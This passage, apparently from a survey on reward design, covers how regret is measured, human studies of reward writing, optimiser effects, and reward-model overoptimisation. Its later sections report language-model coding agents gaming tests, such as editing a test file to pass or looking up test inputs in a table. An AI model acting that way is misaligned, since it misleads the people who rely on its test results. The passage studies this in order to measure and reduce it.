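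They repeated the experiment from six random initial environments to check that the result didn't depend on the starting point, although the appendix mentions five random seeds. In both joint and independent design, the posterior mean had lower regret when the program chose environments for information than when it chose them at random or by difficulty (p < 0.05). One of the revealing environments was a fairly empty road with two other cars, which the difficulty score would rank low even though the current reward led to a crash there.

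The inference in this experiment assumed a more careful designer (β = 1) than the simulated one (β = 0.1 divided by the number of environments). The method therefore worked despite at least one wrong assumption about the designer, though the designer's errors still had the general form that the method assumes. He and Dragan also ran a study with robotics experts, for whom no true reward was available.

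They then measured how well each proposed environment exposed the faults that remained:

Ratio = expected regret in the proposed environment / expected regret across deployment environments

Both expectations average over reward functions drawn from the current posterior. If their average regret is 0.05 in deployment and 0.2 in the proposed environment, the ratio is 4. The information-based method had the highest ratios, so it tended to find environments where the current reward failed, even though it didn't search for failures directly. Its ratios may be higher partly because it also had the lowest deployment regret, which is the denominator.

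Environments chosen this way are useful for finding mistakes but can't show how common the mistakes are. Testing the reward function with g = 1.5 only on the eight-step detour would give a mean regret of 1, but its mean regret across all 20 grass environments is 0.05. He and Dragan avoid this error by choosing informative environments for development and measuring final regret on a random sample from the deployment set. Once the designer has revised the reward function for an environment, another unbiased score requires environments the designer hasn't seen.

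### Weighing a disagreement by its cost

Information gain measures how much a disagreement reveals about the weights and ignores how much a wrong choice would lose. Learning whether g is 1 or 1.5 gains one bit, regardless of whether the wrong choice loses 0.01 points or 100. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, proposes a rule that takes the loss into account. The paper uses the rule to choose where an expert should demonstrate a task, but the rule needs only a probability distribution over true rewards, so it would work equally well with written reward functions.

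For a policy π in environment M, the Bayesian regret is the average loss over the candidate true rewards R:

BR(M, π) = E_R[best value of R in M − value of π under R in M]

The program first finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret in each environment, and then picks the environment where even that policy does worst:

max over M of min over π of BR(M, π)

The 2022 paper calls this minimax Bayesian regret. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis published an extended version under the same title in 2024, where they call it maximin. With linear rewards, the policy that is optimal under the posterior mean has the lowest Bayesian regret, for the same reason that the mean was enough for planning earlier.

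In the grass example, let g be 1 or 1.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.25. With a six-step detour, the detour is better under both values and under the mean, so Bayesian regret is zero. With a detour of ten steps or more, the direct route is better under all three, so Bayesian regret is again zero. With an eight-step detour, the direct route has a penalty of 7.75 under the mean, against 8 for the detour, so the robot takes the direct route. This is the right choice if g is 1 but loses half a point if g is 1.5, so Bayesian regret is 0.25. The rule therefore chooses the environment with the eight-step detour, and applying it doesn't require the true value of g.

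Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example in their slides for the 2024 paper, using two candidate rewards with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and a discount of 0.9 per step. In the first environment, the best guess is optimal under both candidates, so regret is zero. In the second, the best guess earns nothing under the less likely candidate, where a reward worth 0.9¹² was available. The slides give the regret as 0.06, but 0.3 × 0.9¹² is about 0.085. Both values are above zero, so the program chooses the second environment.

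Choosing environments by regret avoids some wasted queries. A rule based only on uncertainty may use queries on a part of the map that no sensible robot would visit. It may also pick a maze with no route to the goal, where regret is close to zero because no policy can do much better than any other. However, the regret rule requires the candidate reward functions to share a common scale, because multiplying one candidate's weights by 100 would make its losses dominate the average.

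In one experiment, an expert walked through mazes with lava and three goal squares, and the program could move the walls between rounds. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the program never learned about the others. Randomly placed walls also failed to reveal all three goals, and some random mazes had no solution. When it chose mazes by regret, the program located all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds.

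Kleine Buening and colleagues then moved to harder tasks, using an approximate version of the rule because the exact one was too slow. They inferred rewards from 50 expert trajectories, trained new policies on those rewards and scored the policies in 10 environments that the expert had never entered. A score of 0 means the policy did no better than acting at random, and 100 means it did as well as the expert.

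| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing by regret beat using a single environment in every task. Its advantage over random choice is less certain, because it appears only in the maze and with the Swimmer, where the standard errors are large (12 points for random choice in the maze and 12 for choice by regret with the Swimmer). For the other two robots, random choice did slightly better, by no more than the standard error. An experimenter with limited computing power would lose little by starting with varied random environments, especially since the number of policies the regret method must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

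Under the regret rule, if Bayesian regret is zero in every environment in the set and the true reward is among the candidates, then planning on the posterior mean is optimal in all of those environments. This guarantee doesn't extend to environments outside the set.

### What the generator leaves out

AIProbe, a tool described in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025), makes it easier to produce large and varied test sets. The user writes a file listing each property of the environment that can vary and its range. On a lava grid, for example, the width can range from 3 to 50 cells and the number of lava tiles from zero to the whole grid. AIProbe uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal intervals and samples from every interval. This prevents the sample from clustering at, say,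 medium-sized grids with little lava.

A separate planner then checks whether each task is possible. On the lava grid, about 6,800 of 10,000 tasks were impossible. In the remaining 3,200 or so, an agent with the correct reward never failed, while an agent whose reward had no penalty for lava failed about 2,100 times. When three agents had to spread out without colliding, removing the collision penalty raised failures from about 100 to about 3,400 out of roughly 9,900 solvable tasks. These counts show that varied sampling can detect a missing penalty, but AIProbe records only whether the agent completes the task, not how much reward it loses. An experimenter measuring regret might also want to keep some of the impossible grids, because a robot that can't reach its target can still stay out of the lava.

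Latin hypercube sampling covers the range of each value well, but not the combinations of values. In the three-agent task, 10,000 configurations covered less than a hundred-millionth of the possible combinations by Mehta and colleagues' own measure. Searching for informative environments can help. *CRED* (2026) searches for environments where a person's choice between two trajectories would reveal the most about the reward weights. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising settings from those already tried.

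Regret can also guide the search for environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) concerns agents that learn to pursue a proxy goal because it coincides with the true goal in most training levels. In a task where the agent has to find cheese, the two goals differed in only 1% of the generated levels. Agents trained on levels selected for high regret still learned the true goal, while agents trained on random levels did not. The selection relied on the generator producing some levels where the goals differed.

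Every test set in this section varies only what someone thought to include. AIProbe varies only what its user lists. He and Dragan's generator always produces two other cars, driving at constant speed, and two cones. A reward function that performs perfectly in all 274,000 of its environments could still fail when a pedestrian steps into the road or the car ahead brakes. The experiment couldn't detect such a failure because the deployment set came from the same generator, with a narrower range of positions for the other cars. He and Dragan acknowledge that if deployment differs drastically from development, the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

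Someone who didn't write the generator can add environments by hand, and He and Dragan suggest loading scenes from recorded driving. Recordings add situations that nobody thought to program, but they may not include rare events.

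## What user studies with hidden rewards found

Most of the experiments on choosing environments used computer programs as designers, but Ratner and colleagues recruited people. They tested whether writing a separate reward for each training environment (independent design) leads to less regret than writing one reward for all of them (joint design). They ran one study in a grid world, a second with a simulated robot arm, and three follow-ups to find out when the result changes.

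### The two main studies

The grid study had 30 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant used both methods on the same five maps, so an unusually quick or careless participant affected both results. This makes the comparison more precise than one between separate groups. Ratner and colleagues timed the work, then computed regret on the 100 test maps.

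Participants also rated six statements about each method, such as whether it was easy, fast or frustrating, and whether they went back and forth a lot between slider values. The answers were consistent enough (Cronbach's alpha of 0.97) for the researchers to average them into one ease-of-use score.

The arm study had 60 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, and used the same measures.

Independent design did better on every measure in both studies. The table gives the F statistic for each difference. A larger F means that chance is a less likely explanation.

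| Measure | Grid world (30 people) | Robot arm (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal regret | 10.32 | 38.66 |
| Augmented regret | 15.33 | 54.68 |
| Time taken | 4.61 | 10.97 |
| Ease of use | 33.63 | 40.76 |

The weakest result is the time saved in the grid world (p = 0.04). All the others have p-values below 0.01.

Averaged over the two studies, independent design led to 69.8% less regret than joint design, took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6% higher on ease of use. These averages combine two quite different tasks. In the grid world, the ease-of-use score rose 134%, from 2.35 for joint design to 5.49 for independent design. If the average gives both studies equal weight, the increase with the arm was about 36%. Readers can't separate the regret results this way because Ratner and colleagues plot the average regrets without stating their values.

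### Reading the F statistics

In the grid world, independent design had a smaller advantage over joint design on augmented regret than on nominal regret, even though F was higher (15.33 versus 10.32). The inference step narrowed the gap by lowering joint design's regret. It left independent design's regret unchanged because independent design always includes that step.

When n people each try two methods,

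F = n × (average difference)² / (variance of the differences)

F can therefore rise when the differences become smaller, if they also become more consistent from person to person. Suppose four designers each have a regret of 1 with independent design, and these regrets with joint design:

| What the robot optimises after joint design | Regrets of the four designers | Average gap | F |
|---|---|---|---|
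| The specified reward, literally | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 4 | 1.8 |
| The posterior mean | 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.5 | 9 |

The inference helps only the fourth designer, whose weights failed badly. The average gap falls by more than half, while F becomes five times as large. Something similar may have happened in the grid study if the inference mainly helped a few participants with very high regret.

F also grows with the number of participants. For nominal regret, F is almost four times as large in the arm study as in the grid study, but the arm study had twice as many people. Dividing F by n and taking the square root gives the average gap in standard deviations, which is about 0.59 for the grid and 0.80 for the arm. On this scale, the advantage in the arm study is only about a third larger. Neither F nor the standardized gap measures how much true reward the robot lost, so experimenters should also report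 the average difference in regret, with a confidence interval.

### When the advantage disappears

No map in the main grid study contained all five terrains. This may suit independent design especially well, because the designer can ignore the sliders for missing terrains. Three follow-ups tested other grid maps, each with 80 participants, 20 for each new set of maps. On average, independent design led to 43.6% less regret and took 25.7% less time, a smaller advantage than in the main studies.

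The first follow-up varied the size of the feasible reward sets and how much the sets for the five maps overlapped. A joint designer has to find weights in the overlap.

People spent longer on maps with small feasible sets, where fewer slider positions work (F = 14.98, p < 0.0001), but small feasible sets also led to lower regret on the test maps (F = 38.69, p < 0.0001). The grass example shows why. If the displays limit g to between 0.8 and 1.2, the designer takes longer to find an acceptable value than if they limit it to between 2/3 and 2, because the range is less than a third as wide. But every value in the narrower range leads to the right route in environment 3, while half the values in the wider range lead to the wrong one.

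Small overlaps lowered regret too (F = 8.1, p < 0.01). Regret was highest when the feasible sets and their overlap were both large, and lowest when both were small. An experimenter who chooses training maps that people find easy may therefore allow many wrong answers.

Independent design reduced regret most clearly when the feasible sets were large, meaning that many weights worked on each map. When the sets were small, the reduction was smaller and not significant. A small set makes each map hard on its own, so dividing the problem doesn't make it much easier. Independent design helps most when each map is easy but few weights work on all of them.

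Ratner and colleagues also expected joint design to take longer when the overlap was small. Larger overlaps did save time in an analysis of both methods together (p < 0.01), but the evidence for joint design alone was weak (p = 0.11).

The effects of set size and overlap are less certain than their p-values suggest. The researchers used only one set of five maps for each of the four combinations, so any other difference between those sets, such as longer routes, could have produced the same results. The comparison between the two design methods avoids this problem because each participant used both methods on the same maps.

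In the second follow-up, each map contained two, three, four or all five of the terrains. Ratner and colleagues predicted that independent design would help only in the middle of this range. With two terrains, the trade-offs are trivial with either method. With all five, an independent designer has to consider every weight on every map, just as a joint designer does.

The results broadly fitted the prediction. Independent design tended to do better with three or four terrains per map, and the methods performed about equally with two or five. The ease-of-use scores are the strongest evidence, since the differences at three and four terrains remained significant after a correction for 28 comparisons. The differences in regret and time were not significant after correction. They appeared only when the researchers compared the two methods directly at each number of terrains, and the paper gives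 no p-values for those comparisons.

The third follow-up changed the number of training maps from five to three, seven or nine. Independent design again had lower regret overall (F = 9.68, p < 0.01) and higher ease-of-use scores (F = 20.65, p < 0.0001), but it was significantly faster only with five maps. This may be because extra maps make joint design harder but also give independent designers more reward functions to write.

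Ratner and colleagues conclude that independent design saves the most time with a moderate number of maps. Five maps may also have looked best because they chose those five by hand, then made the other sets by adding or removing maps at random. The groups with three, seven and nine maps had 20 participants each, compared with 30 in the main grid study, so a time difference of the same size was less likely to be statistically significant.

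### How far to trust the comparison

Everyone in the main grid study used independent design before joint design. People usually improve with practice, especially when they see the same maps and targets again, so the order probably favoured joint design, as Ratner and colleagues point out. But participants may also have been tired or bored by then, which could have made joint design seem harder.

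The arm study removes much of this doubt. After a pilot showed strong learning effects, the researchers varied which method came first, and independent design still did better on every measure. The follow-ups reused the grid study's procedure, apparently including its fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have affected their results too.

Mechanical Turk workers are also not a good sample of the people who write reward functions for robots. They may give up on a difficult joint design sooner than an engineer would, which would exaggerate the advantage of independent design. Ratner and colleagues don't report how many participants matched all five targets in joint design. If most did, their regret came from weights that worked in training and failed elsewhere; otherwise, they may have stopped too early.

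Because participants saw the target behaviour, the measured regret also leaves out any mistakes people make when they have to imagine it.

Other gaps make the results hard to reproduce. None of the paper's ten numbered equations defines regret or its scale, and the paper gives no value for β, the assumed skill of the designer. Some of the degrees of freedom, which depend on how many observations a test uses, don't fit the stated samples. The main grid study has 30 degrees of freedom, but 30 participants would normally give 29. The follow-up study recruited 80 people, but its test of time against feasible set size has 568 degrees of freedom, about what 114 people with five maps each would give if the analysis counted every map as a separate observation.

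These problems make the size of the advantage uncertain, but they give little reason to think joint design is better. Independent design led to lower regret on two very different tasks, and the result held when the researchers varied the order.

### Later studies with people

No one appears to have replicated these studies as of October 2026. Very few later experiments have asked people to write reward functions and measured the regret against a hidden true reward. He and Dragan reused both design methods but measured regret only with a simulated designer.

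Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave 15 participants a similar task. Participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger, then filled in a table of scores meant to produce the same behaviour. Each score applied to an action taken while some fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers computed the optimal behaviour under each table and checked whether it matched the video.

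Participants got 47% of the 45 reward functions right but only 18% of the goals, which they gave by listing the facts that should be true at the end. Many listed intermediate facts, such as holding the suitcase, that were no longer true when the video finished. Rani and colleagues then made new videos that highlighted when facts became false and tested five more people, who got 67% of the reward functions and 73% of the goals right. These five people gave only 15 answers of each type, so their two scores differ by one answer.

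These percentages are more like training scores than the regrets in the 2018 studies, because Rani and colleagues tested each reward function only in the environment from the video. A reward function that would fail elsewhere could count as correct. Booth and colleagues found a large gap even among experts: 83% wrote reward functions that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote ones that also worked when they were in opposite corners.

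Rani and colleagues also counted a reward function as correct if the target was one of several optimal behaviours, which was true of four of the 45. This criterion is as lenient as best-case regret, so a reward table filled with zeros would pass because it makes every behaviour optimal.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does measure regret in a study with people, but the participants didn't write the reward functions. Seven people gave feedback in a total of 35 trials, and an algorithm used it to infer a reward for each of four tile colours. The paper defines regret as

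Regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

R_inferred is the true reward earned by the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward, R_true is the highest true reward available, and R_random is the true reward a random policy earns. A regret of 0 is therefore perfect, 1 is no better than a random policy, and above 1 is worse than one.

Choosing at random among flights A, B and C has an average true cost of 11.67, so buying A gives a regret of 0.27 on this scale. Readers may find a random policy easier to picture than the worst possible one, but this scale has the same weakness as proportional regret, because adding the $108 seat would reduce the regret to 0.04.

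Participants in the user study for *CRED* received instructions on what to value, then answered six questions per task about which of two trajectories they preferred. The researchers measured the correlation between the inferred and true rewards. In a tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 for their method and 0.75 and 0.51 for two others. These results are useful for comparing learning methods, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee low regret, for much the same reason that a small angle between two sets of weights doesn't.

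Studies of practitioners come closer to ordinary reward design. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions. They picked the function that trained better agents in 65% of cases when they saw only the formulas, and in 93% when they also saw a score for how well each formula agreed with the expert's ranking. These percentages don't measure how much reward participants lost when they chose wrongly. Muslimani and colleagues later had practitioners write the weights themselves for Lunar Lander. In one condition, participants received the same kind of score for each reward function they proposed and could use it to choose their next weights.

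Researchers also run similar tests with language models as designers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code. The researchers withhold each environment's supplied reward function, which they call the reference reward. But five of the six methods choose between reward functions using the trained policies' benchmark scores, so a high final score for those methods partly reflects repeated attempts to raise that same score.

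Two of the researchers also watched the trained policies. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a very small sample, and both worked on the paper. However, the researchers also wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. If the reference reward were w*, the scripts would have fairly low regret, even though few people would call the movement walking.

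## How the optimiser changes the verdict

A humanoid robot may walk badly because its reward function is bad, or because its optimiser never found the good walk that the reward function favours. Experimenters compute regret from behaviour, so either fault can raise it. A poor optimiser can also hide a fault in the reward function by missing the harmful behaviour that scores highest.

### Splitting the loss

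Let ξ̂ be the trajectory the optimiser actually returns, while ξ(w̃, M) remains the one that exact optimisation of the specified reward would return. The total loss then has two parts:

Total loss = [w*·φ(ξ(w*, M)) − w*·φ(ξ(w̃, M))] + [w*·φ(ξ(w̃, M)) − w*·φ(ξ̂)]

The first bracket is the loss due to the reward function, which would remain with a perfect optimiser. The second is the loss due to the optimiser, which is negative when a failed search happens to increase the true reward.

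In the car trip example, the designer forgot to include braking in the reward function, so an exact optimiser chooses a route through the city centre. Suppose another navigation program saves compute by checking only some of the routes.

| Weights | Routes checked | Route chosen | Total loss | Reward's share | Optimiser's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking forgotten | All three | City centre | 9 | 9 | 0 |
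| Braking forgotten | Motorway, ring road | Motorway | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| True weights | All three | Motorway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights | Ring road, city centre | Ring road | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The program that checks only the two main roads makes a bad reward function look perfect. If a better program later replaces it, the regret jumps from 0 to 9 with the same reward function. Running the main-roads program on the true weights w* doesn't reveal the problem, because its regret is zero there too.

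An exact planner reveals a flaw in the specified reward, but only in environments small enough to solve. In larger ones, the experimenter can look for any behaviour that beats ξ̂ on the specified reward and score that behaviour with w*. The hopping and rocking scripts for the simulated humanoid worked this way.

### Rewards for agents with limits

An exact optimiser can't do better with any reward function than with the true one. A limited agent sometimes can, as Singh, Lewis and Barto found with a creature that gets hungry and thirsty. Fitness counted only the steps without hunger, yet the best reward function in their search also favoured quenching thirst. Booth and colleagues give the function's four values for a version of the task that never ends: −0.05 when the creature is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is only thirsty and 0.5 when it is neither. A hungry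 creature therefore gains 0.04 per step by not being thirsty.

A small bonus for not being thirsty can help a creature that plans only three steps ahead. The creature starts out thirsty and must drink before it can eat. Water is two moves away, and food is two moves beyond the water. Drinking and eating each take a step, so the earliest meal comes on the sixth step. Under the true reward, every three-step plan scores zero, so the creature has no reason to head for the water. With the bonus, it walks to the water and drinks on the third step. The food is then within its planning range, and it eats on the sixth. A creature that could plan six steps ahead wouldn't need the bonus.

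Sorg, Singh and Lewis concluded more generally that a designer can use the reward function to make up for an agent's limits. This complicates the split above. With the true reward, the short-sighted creature's whole loss falls in the optimiser's share, but the designer can reduce that share by changing only the reward. The optimiser's share therefore depends on both the reward and the optimiser.

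The bonus also has to stay small, or an exact optimiser may keep a hungry creature at the water forever. One expert studied by Booth and colleagues wrote a reward function that gave a hungry creature 0.5 for every step without thirst. When food and water were in opposite corners, the optimal behaviour was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

### Reward functions fitted to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward function's success depends on the algorithm that learns from it. They used the same task and the same kind of four-value reward function, with episodes of 200 steps. After removing functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, they had 5,196 left. They trained ten agents on each function with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of every action, and counted the steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes.

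They then ranked the functions again after changing one setting at a time, either the learning rate, which controls how fast the estimates change, or the discount factor γ, which controls how much later rewards count. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function earned a total of about 94,000 with γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 with γ = 0.99, averaged over 1,000 new runs.

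The rankings also changed between algorithms. For 107 reward functions the experts wrote, the correlations between the rankings under four learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The true metric itself ranked first under two of the four, PPO and A2C.

These low correlations probably exaggerate the problem a little. Each score is an average of only ten runs, so noise alone would make two rankings disagree. The scores also cover the whole of training, so a reward function that produces the right behaviour slowly scores lower than one that produces it quickly, even if both agents end up behaving identically. Changing γ can also change which behaviour is optimal, so some of the differences come from the problem being solved rather than how well the agent solves it.

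For the human part of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, from four American universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent was in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a 6×6 grid, which proved hard, so the other 18 had a 4×4 grid. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions. All but one added rewards beyond the true metric, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

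The researchers tested the submitted reward functions with value iteration, which computes near-optimal behaviour directly. This rules out the learning algorithm as a cause of failure, so the failures it finds are mostly due to the reward function, though some may be due to each expert's own discount factor γ, which the test kept. In this test, 53% of the experts had written a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

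To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, instead of the experts' own, on every reward function each expert had tried. They counted an expert's final function as overfitted if one of that expert's earlier functions beat it by more than 20,000 steps without hunger, over 5,000 episodes, with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangement, 15 (68%) submitted an overfitted function. One of them had tried a function that earned 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN, then submitted another that earned 1,031.

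The threshold is only 2% of the million steps in those episodes, and an expert who tried many functions had more chances to exceed it. Overfitting would also imply that the final function did better than the earlier ones with the expert's own algorithm, which the test doesn't check. Some of the 15 may simply have picked badly. Still, the result shows that experts often discard a reward function that would have worked much better with a different learner.

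The experts' comments as they worked help to explain the 53%. Most (83%) chose numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One gave 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stays at the water collects the 0.3 on nearly every step, for close to 60 points an episode. Under that expert's full reward function, the optimal behaviour is to drink until time runs out. A weak learner might never discover this, in which case its designer would see nothing wrong.

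### When more optimisation lowers the true reward

Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot one point for each room it cleans and one for each pass of its brush. The true reward is three points for each clean room minus one for each pass, because brushing wears out the carpet. There are four rooms, each needs at least one pass, and the robot has time for twelve passes.

| Stage of training | Rooms | Passes | Specified reward | True reward | Regret |
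|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Early | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Late | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| End | 4 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

Both rewards rise while there are rooms left to clean. Once all four are clean, the robot can raise its score only by brushing them again, which lowers the true reward. An experimenter who stopped training halfway would therefore call the reward function perfect, even though training to the end would show that the result is no better than leaving the robot switched off.

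Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this pattern geometrically. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space.

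An optimiser that climbs as steeply as it can first moves straight in the direction of the specified reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face of the solid, it turns to follow that face. The specified reward still rises, but the true reward may start to fall. In the cleaning example, the path turns when the robot runs out of rooms.

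To see how often this happens, the researchers drew random pairs of true and specified rewards in small simulated environments and increased the strength of optimisation step by step. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of experiments. These reward functions were random, and the mistakes people make when specifying rewards may be better or worse. The other 80.7% of experiments were not all harmless, because a true reward that never falls can still level off far below the best available.

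Karwowski and colleagues also prove that an optimiser can avoid the fall by stopping early, if the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. It should stop when

gain in specified reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the specified reward vector

Here the designer measures distance, angle and length in the space of frequencies. If rooms and passes are the axes of that space, the specified weights (1, 1) have length 1.41 and lie 63 degrees from the true weights (3, −1), so the threshold is 1.26. Cleaning new rooms gains 1.41 per unit of distance, but extra passes gain only 1, which is below the threshold. The robot therefore stops after four rooms, which is the best point.

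The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. If each pass were really worth a point, the true weights (3, 1) would be well within 63 degrees, and stopping after four passes would earn 16 of a possible 24. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct θ, which an experimenter can calculate from the hidden w* but an ordinary designer has to guess.

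### Gold reward models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models. Developers often train these using a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their true quality falls. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which serves the same purpose as the hidden w*.

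One of their optimisers, best-of-n, writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward under best-of-n would peak at 0.83 with about 43 answers, then fall to 0.66 at 1,000 answers and 0.16 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

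Noise in the proxy doesn't fully explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed errors, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the expected gold score, though by less than the rise in proxy score. The proxy must therefore also have systematic errors among the answers it scores highest.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward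 model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

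where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The square root of log M fitted the measured peaks well, but for the smallest proxy log M did almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact shape is uncertain. The experiments also used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy.

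### Hidden tests for coding agents

In programming, the visible score is often the share of tests a program passes, and researchers can keep other tests hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features, the way a database query might join two tables and then group the results.

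Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their hidden scores varied widely. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three strategies for revising the code. The other agents' gaps depended more on the strategy. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap when the search always kept the program with the best visible score, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest with a branching search. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. Larger tasks also had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

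Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but the term is too strong for some of it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, but another may have tried to build the whole system and made ordinary mistakes in connecting its parts. Both programs lose hidden score, so the distinction doesn't affect the measured regret, but it matters a good deal when deciding what to fix.

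The optimiser's starting point can also change the verdict. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle in which they combine given numbers to reach a target. A model received reward when a test file returned a pass, and it could edit that file. The researchers separately recorded whether the answer was correct and never used this in training.

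A correct answer and a rigged test earn the same specified reward, so regret ranges from zero in the best case to the whole value of the task in the worst. Which of the two a model learns to produce depends on which it finds first. Of eight models, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six on 15,599 example solutions, of which about 1.2% cheated, and repeated the training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, now cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely output and on 85% when it sampled at random. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. The same reward function therefore looked harmless or useless depending on the model and a small part of its earlier training.

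*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a leaky evaluator supplies the training reward and the researchers keep a strict one for auditing. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared coding agents on clear and ambiguous problems and found far more cheating on the ambiguous ones, though there were only nine of those. Cheating generally fell as models solved more problems, but its results don't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks.

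### From hidden scores to regret

Regret needs the best achievable true score, which most of these studies don't have. Nobody knows the best possible answer to a prompt under a gold reward model. A curve that rises and falls still gives a lower limit, because the best achievable score is at least as high as the peak:

Regret at the end ≥ highest true score observed − final true score

In the invented best-of-n example, choosing from 60,000 answers has a regret of at least 0.67. When an experimenter compares two reward functions on the same task, the unknown best score cancels, so the difference between their final true scores equals the difference in regret.

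SpecBench comes closer to measuring regret. Every task has a reference program that passes all the tests, so the best hidden score is 100%, and regret in hidden score is 100% minus the agent's score. The reported gap is the visible score minus the hidden score, which equals the regret only if the agent passes every visible test. An agent that passes 60% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones has a gap of 10 points and a regret of 50. In Countdown-Code, the true score is exact, and the regret on any solvable puzzle is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

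A gold model or a hidden test suite is also a stand-in for what people want. Low regret against it means the optimiser scored well on a second measure, which can have its own faults.

### What follows for a very capable optimiser

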